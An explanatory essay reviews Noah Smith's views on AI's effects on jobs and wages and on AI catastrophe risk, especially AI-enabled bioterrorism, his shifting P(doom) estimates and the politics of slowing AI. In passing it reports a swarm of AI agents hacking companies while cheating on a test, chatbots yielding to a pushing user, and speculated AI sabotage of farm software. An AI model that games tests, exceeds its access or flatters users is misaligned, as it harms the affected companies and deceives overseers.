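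Newer figures support him better. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) attributed about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power infrastructure, so most of the expense is, for now, specific to AI. But he also projected that the American data centers under way would need at least as much electricity as all American homes use, so competition over energy is a real possibility.

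Smith had three other worries. A few owners of AI could become "quadrillionaires" while everyone else got a 10% raise. Comparative advantage could shift faster than people can retrain. For example, if AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved on to something more valuable, the medical schools would have closed by then. And AI might own itself, in which case its profits would no longer go to people.

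### Would the jobs pay a living wage?

Comparative advantage ensures that people have useful work to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work with compute that rents for $3, no employer would pay that person more than $3 for the hour. Wages can therefore stay high only if the compute needed to replace an hour of human work stays expensive.

A reader named Johannes Hoefler doubted that it would, because microchips and solar panels had become exponentially cheaper as demand for them rose. Smith answered in an update to the post that his argument holds however abundant AI becomes. He reasoned that more AI makes society richer, so people spend more and bid up the price of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of using AI for anything else therefore rises "without limit".

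This confuses the total value of AI with the value of one more unit of it. Imagine ten engineering jobs worth $2,000 each to an AI's owner, ten medical appointments worth $1,000 each, and thousands of odd jobs worth $5 each. With ten units of compute, the owner uses them all for engineering, and moving one to medicine means giving up a $2,000 job. With thirty, AI does all the engineering and medicine, and the last ten units do odd jobs. Total value has risen from $20,000 to $30,050, but providing one more appointment now means giving up only a $5 job. The human doctor has lost her patients and is competing for the odd jobs.

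Smith could reply that a richer society would think of new $2,000 jobs. It might, and wages would then hold up, but that depends on whether demand for AI grows faster than the supply of compute, which the theory of comparative advantage doesn't settle. A commenter who thought the fear of AI was silly pointed out that "computer" used to be a human profession, but the example better supports the fear. Chips are still scarce, and computing is worth far more in total than it was then, yet nobody makes a living doing sums by hand. The human computers could move to work that machines couldn't do, but no such work is left in Smith's scenario.

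Another reader, writing on Noahpinion, thought that handing a job to a person could come to take more effort than it saved. With enough compute, having AI do our work would be like zipping our own flies, which takes less effort than arranging for someone else to do it. Marc's secretary is worth hiring partly because explaining a letter takes much less time than typing it.

Smith pointed readers to a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whose results fall between the two sides. In the model, workers do well as long as some tasks remain that only people can do. When machines take over the last of these tasks, human labor abruptly stops complementing machines and becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages collapse, though not to zero. Smith took this as support for his view that people won't become obsolete. It supports his title's claim that jobs will be "plentiful"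 much better than its claim that they will be "high-paying". Smith noted that this is only one model. In the same paper, Korinek and Suh also find that scarce land and energy could push wages down over time, while AI-driven innovation could push them up.

### The 2026 restatement

In July 2025 Smith was still mostly arguing with pessimists. In *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy*, Smith (2025) attributed much of the alarm to "brainworms", ideas that people repeat without thinking about them. The next year he reposted the 2024 argument with a new preface. He now wrote that the danger is really that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", leaving too little for people, rather than take all the jobs.

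In the preface, Smith said that many readers had missed the conditions. He had only claimed that people might always have good jobs, and that one possible reason was a limit on AI that didn't apply to humans. This is mostly fair, since the original had a section headed "'Possible' doesn't mean 'guaranteed'". But Smith, who this time was responsible for the title himself, also called the good outcome "perhaps even likely" and wrote in an update that no quantity of AI could overturn the argument.

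In 2024 Smith had called it an open question whether governments would need to intervene, but in the 2026 preface he invited readers to see the post as a case for limiting data centers, perhaps through laws that keep enough land and energy for people rather than the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted. In 2022 he and Roon had counted AI companies' "gobbling up more physical resources" as good news, because it would eventually make human workers the scarce resource.

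A reader on Noahpinion objected to reserving land for humans because data centers take up very little of it. The reader agreed that electricity was a real issue and that some households might need protection from higher bills. That seems right for now, and it suggests that protections should start with electricity. Smith, however, fears a future in which AI is valuable enough to outbid people for land.

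### The AI boom and jobs so far

By the fall of 2026, the argument had moved to what AI was already doing for workers. *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (Krugman, September 30, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal poll in which only 28% of Americans wanted AI to move full speed ahead. Krugman thought one reason was that companies had never spent so much to create so few jobs. Business construction had been flat under President Trump despite the boom, and construction made up only about a third of a data center's cost.

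Smith (2026) replied five days later in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. He said that anyone asking about jobs should count jobs, not spending. Construction employment had grown since the AI boom began in late 2022, both in number and as a share of the workforce, and construction workers' real wages had been rising since mid-2022. Data from Goldman Sachs showed the biggest job gains among the kinds of workers that data centers need. Growth paused in 2025, which Smith blamed on Trump's deportations, since about 13% of construction workers are undocumented.

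The Goldman Sachs data are his best evidence. The overall rise could have had other causes, and it stalled in 2025, when five of the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on investment. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the buildout would average about 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032, more than the American railroad, canal or highway booms, so even a third of the cost would be about 1.2% of GDP a year. Krugman could still be right that each dollar creates few jobs.

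None of this tests Smith's 2024 argument, because these are jobs building AI's infrastructure, and the argument is about what happens once AI can do everyone's work. Smith conceded that nobody knows how AI will affect income distribution in the long run, and thought ordinary Americans could be getting more out of the boom than they were.

The construction jobs also depend on the spending continuing. The big technology companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time in 2026, so they were relying more on borrowing and leases. In September, Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026) compared AI's place in public life with that of railroads, factories and oil between 1870 and 1970. His post "AI vs. the railroads" followed on October 15 and led to a conversation about a possible bust with Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View. The introduction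 to the recording, *Noah Smith and Azeem Azhar discuss the AI boom* (Smith and Azhar, 2026), gave no forecast, and Smith wrote that he didn't think they had "reached any firm conclusions".

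## Why did he become more afraid of AI in 2026?

Smith became more afraid because AI models began to write software and carry out long tasks on their own, which he had not foreseen. He now worries most that someone will use an obedient AI to engineer a pandemic, and he puts the chance of this bringing down civilization at about 10%. He still doubts that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would choose to kill people.

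### "It's just a chatbot"

In late 2022, the release of ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model (LLM), alarmed people who had long worried about AI. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Smith answered them in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023).

He listed six ways humanity could die quickly, including nuclear war, bioweapons and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a language model to cause any of them, because the models only talked, and only when someone prompted them. They might teach terrorists to make weapons, but only by repeating what a search engine could already find. They might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots do that too, so Smith thought dangerous weapons needed safeguards against human madness in any case. He also expected a malicious chatbot to cause some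 smaller harm first, which would put people on their guard.

The comparison with search engines was weak. In *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces yourself. A reader on Noahpinion objected more broadly in 2023 that people feared how fast AI was improving and what it might lead to, not the current chatbots.

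Smith had quoted a scenario in which AI programs steal money from a bank, order biological material from a lab and pay someone to release it. He dismissed the scenario because language models couldn't do such things unless people built them to. By 2026, companies were building models to act on computers, and Smith described a similar scenario as his main fear.

### Coexisting with a superintelligence

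Smith was still fairly calm in *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025). He wrote that guessing what a superintelligence would do was like ants five million years ago guessing what humans would do to their anthills. He couldn't rule out that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but he didn't think that was a reason never to build one, because people who reasoned that way about farming would have remained hunter-gatherers. He also promised to explain what did scare him about AI.

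He thought that an AI able to control the physical world would be smart enough to see that cooperation would benefit it more than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expected the same of AI. This inference is shaky, because people cooperate partly out of need for one another, and an AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and robots wouldn't need people. Smith later compared such an AI to the European settlers in America, who were richer than the people they displaced but not peaceful toward them.

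That month he also debated Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of AI ending humanity at about 50%. They disagreed about whether an AI that nobody had programmed to be good would make itself good, or at least harmless. Smith put the risk of human extinction at 0.1%.

### What he had missed

Two months later he sounded much gloomier. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 13, 2026), he described how his pet rabbit had accidentally bitten his finger. If the rabbit had been a tiger, he wrote, he would have died. People keep pets that are weaker than they are, but he thought they were about to share the planet with something more intelligent than themselves.

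Readers asked what had changed his mind. Smith replied in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he had been in a bad mood because his rabbit was sick, but that he had also become much more worried about AI that kills people. He had always expected something smarter to succeed humanity, and he could still picture AIs running civilization while looking after people.

Smith said his mistake in 2023 had been to treat a language model as if it could only be a chatbot. Computer code is also a language, and an easier one for a model to learn, because a computer can check whether a program works. A model that writes and runs programs can affect anything that software controls. Smith admitted that he probably should have anticipated this.

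He then considered three dangers. A robot uprising worried him least in the near term, because robots were still rudimentary and AI would need people to do its physical work for years. Mass starvation worried him more, because nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, which AI would soon write. If an AI sabotaged that software, there might be too few programmers left to repair it. As evidence that programmers' skills were fading, he cited an Anthropic trial in which developers who learned a new coding tool with AI's help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. The quiz result is weak evidence that a famine is likely, and Smith thought a rival company's AI could probably fix the tractors.

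Smith's first reason was the risk of bioterrorism. He cited a test of how well people and AI models solve practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. He also expected competition to push laboratories into letting AI work without supervision.

By his own account, though, that pressure is strongest where data is plentiful, results are easy to verify and there are "no physical bottlenecks". Virology doesn't fit that description well because somebody still has to do the experiments, and the test measured only answers to questions. In August 2026, Stanford researchers reported using AI to create new viruses that infect bacteria. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) noted that such work still takes a huge amount of manual lab work, which is an obstacle for anyone trying to make a weapon.

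### Genies and gods

Early in 2026 Smith returned to Doom Debates for an episode that Shapira titled *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Smith now expected AI to pass through three stages, which he called chatbot, genie and god. He concluded that "a genie is more dangerous than a god", because a genie is enormously powerful but does whatever its owner says, and some owners will want terrible things. A god has aims of its own, and he saw little reason for those to include killing us.

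He had assumed that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would start to disobey or drift off course as they became more powerful. Instead they worked alone for longer and longer while still pursuing the goal a person had set.

For this reason, Smith said that his P(doom) falls when AI agents go off track. A disobedient AI might refuse an order to kill, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to treat a false missile alarm as an attack. Small disasters also serve as warnings. American authorities started watching fertilizer sales closely only after Timothy McVeigh's bombing in Oklahoma City.

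But unreliable AI can also cause the disaster. Smith thought the second most likely route to catastrophe was an AI misunderstanding an instruction and accidentally creating a deadly virus. An AI that helps a terrorist has usually failed to follow its maker's rules. Much of AI safety research is about making AI follow those rules reliably, which would also help with the problem Smith describes.

### Where the 10% comes from

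Smith's estimates cover different outcomes:

| Outcome | Estimate | When he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.1% | December 2025 |
| Collapse of civilization | "maybe" 1% | early 2026, describing his earlier view |
| Extinction or collapse through misuse of an obedient AI | about 10% | early 2026 |
| Collapse of civilization through AI-enabled bioterrorism | about 10% | August 2026 |
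| "World-changing" destruction through AI-enabled bioterrorism | about 30% | August 2026 |

The tenfold rise is therefore in Smith's estimate of the risk of collapse, and he supplied the starting figure afterwards. His estimate of the risk that a superintelligence would kill on its own initiative stayed about the same. When Shapira suggested that perhaps half of the 10% was the risk of a permanent collapse, Smith declined to give a number because he didn't know whether the survivors could rebuild. He didn't give a deadline for the 10% either, though he spoke of having a clearer idea of AI over the next 20 years or so.

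He reached the figure partly by asking the leading AI models. They began at 1.5%, and he "badgered" them with further considerations until they reached 10%, about the highest he could get. Smith thought the models might tend to avoid saying that AI will kill people, so he considered it significant that they went that high. But he pushed only for higher estimates, and chatbots often give way to a user who keeps pushing. He could have tested this by pressing the same models to go lower. Their first answer is better evidence than their last, and it is close to his own earlier figure for collapse.

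He also relied on surveys. He told Shapira that forecasts by AI insiders in a 2023 study had clustered around zero and 10%, and that people should act as if the 10% group were right. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026), he cited a survey of thousands of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and the average was between 15% and 20%. These answers covered every way AI might cause a disaster, including the rogue superintelligence that Smith considers unlikely, so they can't be used to justify a 10% chance for bioterrorism alone.

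Smith acknowledged that his number was rough. He told Shapira that he was no biologist, and that he would lower it if someone showed him that engineering such a virus will always be very hard. He also said that the gap between his 10% and Shapira's 50% made no real difference to the direction policy should take. That is his best defense, since even the models' initial estimate of 1.5% would be a very large risk of losing civilization.

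### The quarrel with biologists

*Here's how we're all going to die* (August 28, 2026) was Smith's fullest account of his fear of AI. In its opening story, set in 2029, an angry teenager uses a Chinese model without safeguards to design deadly viruses and find a lab that will make them. The infection spreads before anyone notices, and the vaccines come too late. Smith wrote that this was the first apocalyptic vision he had found plausible and that he considered it a bigger and nearer danger than climate change.

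He listed five common reasons for staying calm:

- AI will make vaccines.
- Doomsday viruses don't occur in nature.
- Designing one is extremely hard.
- Terrorists lack laboratory experience.
- Nobody has done it yet.

None of them reassured him. He argued that even if AI could design a vaccine within hours, distributing it would take far longer, as it did with Covid.

Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on computers and develops AI tools for designing proteins, wrote a rebuttal that Doug Belshaw quotes at length in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*. Wilke accepted that an AI-designed agent might one day kill hundreds or a few thousand people, but he was confident that nobody would kill millions this way for at least a few decades.

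Wilke's main argument was that viruses face a trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness. Common flu infects the upper airways and passes easily between people, while H5N1 bird flu infects the lower lungs, which makes it more severe but limits its spread. Nobody has done the basic science needed to get around such trade-offs, and he thought expecting AI to do so without long and expensive experiments was closer to religion than science. He also thought Covid was close to the worst a pandemic could be, because it was mild enough for many people to ignore. He accused Smith of fear-mongering to sell subscriptions.

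The point about experiments is strong. The claim about Covid is weaker, because the Black Death and the smallpox that struck Native Americans, both of which Smith had mentioned to Shapira, killed far larger shares of the people they reached. The victims had no modern medicine, but these epidemics show that a disease can be both very deadly and very widespread.

Smith answered the biologists as a group in *AI biosecurity* (December 4, 2026), a post and recorded conversation with the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. He argued that natural viruses kill as a side effect of reproducing, whereas a person could design one to kill. This explains why nature might not have produced the worst possible virus, but it doesn't show that anyone can overcome the physical limits Wilke described.

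Smith also argued that experts keep underestimating AI. In October the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI proved it within weeks. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, but AI had already done so by April 2025. Smith granted that biology isn't mathematics. The difference matters because a computer can check a proof, but somebody has to test a virus. He was more persuasive about timing. Even if AI isn't dangerous today, it may be by the time society has built its defenses.

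He found support in Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who works on defenses against pandemics. Smith quoted a September post in which Esvelt replied to other scientists, one of whom had called people "totally miscalibrated" about the risk. Esvelt asked his colleagues not to declare confidently that nothing biological could bring down civilization. A careful scientist who saw a way to do it would keep quiet, so the lack of public evidence proves little. That weakens the argument that nobody has done it yet, but it leaves outsiders with no good way to check the danger. Esvelt's post supports taking the possibility seriously but doesn't specifically support the 10% figure.

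Other virologists disagreed about how seriously to take such warnings. In *The Real Risk of AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber and Wiley, 2026), Jason Kaelber of Rutgers University considered the danger real but not a threat to civilization. Angela Rasmussen was more dismissive, describing biosecurity "scenarios" in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) as speculative fiction, usually told by people without evidence. That criticism could also be made of Smith's story about the teenager. Every step has to succeed, and the vivid telling makes it easy to forget how unlikely that may be.

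There is better evidence that people will try. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), Kaelber noted that Anthropic had disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its AI, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

Wilke wanted better disease surveillance, vaccines, antiviral drugs and cleaner indoor air, and Smith's list of defenses was similar. But Smith thought these wouldn't be enough, because nobody can patch a human body the way programmers patch software. He wanted the world to work equally hard at stopping anyone from creating such pathogens.

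### The politics of slowing AI

Smith told Shapira that a 10% risk justified "drastic action", but that choosing the right measure, such as a pause in AI development, was "beyond me". He was sure only that people were not scared enough. A couple of years earlier, he would have said their level of fear was about right.

Smith said campaigners should begin by warning about bioterrorism using today's AI agents, and bring up superintelligence only after that had worked, because officials never take drastic action against something unlike anything they have seen. He accused Yudkowsky and Shapira of achieving nothing by doing the reverse, and said that people in Washington always began by asking whether he was "with the Yudkowsky people". Shapira replied that some officials did support Yudkowsky's message.

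In September, a warning about superintelligence did move politicians, which partly contradicted Smith. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were racing toward superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Smith reported that Barack Obama then urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and that Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed. But Coxon's warning followed an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked several companies while trying to cheat on a test, and Amodei gave that attack as one reason for his alarm. This fits Smith's view that people respond to a large danger after seeing a small version of it.

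Smith's own advice, in the post's subtitle, was to make both skeptics and China "properly scared". Later that month he listed five groups that opposed a slowdown: the Trump administration, investors, libertarians and techno-optimists, people who feared losing the race to China, and progressives who had long insisted that AI didn't work. He was hardest on the progressives, who he said couldn't admit that the "techbros" had built something that works. He also cited polls in which majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast and worried about its threat to humanity, and he called this unity remarkable.

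In *Roundup #89* (October 2026), he discussed a model of the slowdown by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. In the model, every AI company wants to race ahead, but everyone could die if AI becomes too powerful before safety research catches up. A company with a comfortable lead can slow down until its rivals get close. If nobody leads, the companies have to slow down together, and each must be able to check that the others aren't cheating. When the risk is high enough, slowing down is the only rational choice.

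Smith liked the model but warned that small changes in assumptions can reverse such results, as they did when strategists applied game theory to nuclear war. He also doubted the model's premise, because a slowdown helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime, and he wasn't sure it was advancing much.

Smith's argument about bioterrorism adds another reason for a slowdown, because governments could use the time to improve air filtering and disease detection even if safety research made no progress. But a slowdown by American companies alone would not stop the teenager in his story, who uses a Chinese model less capable than the best available.
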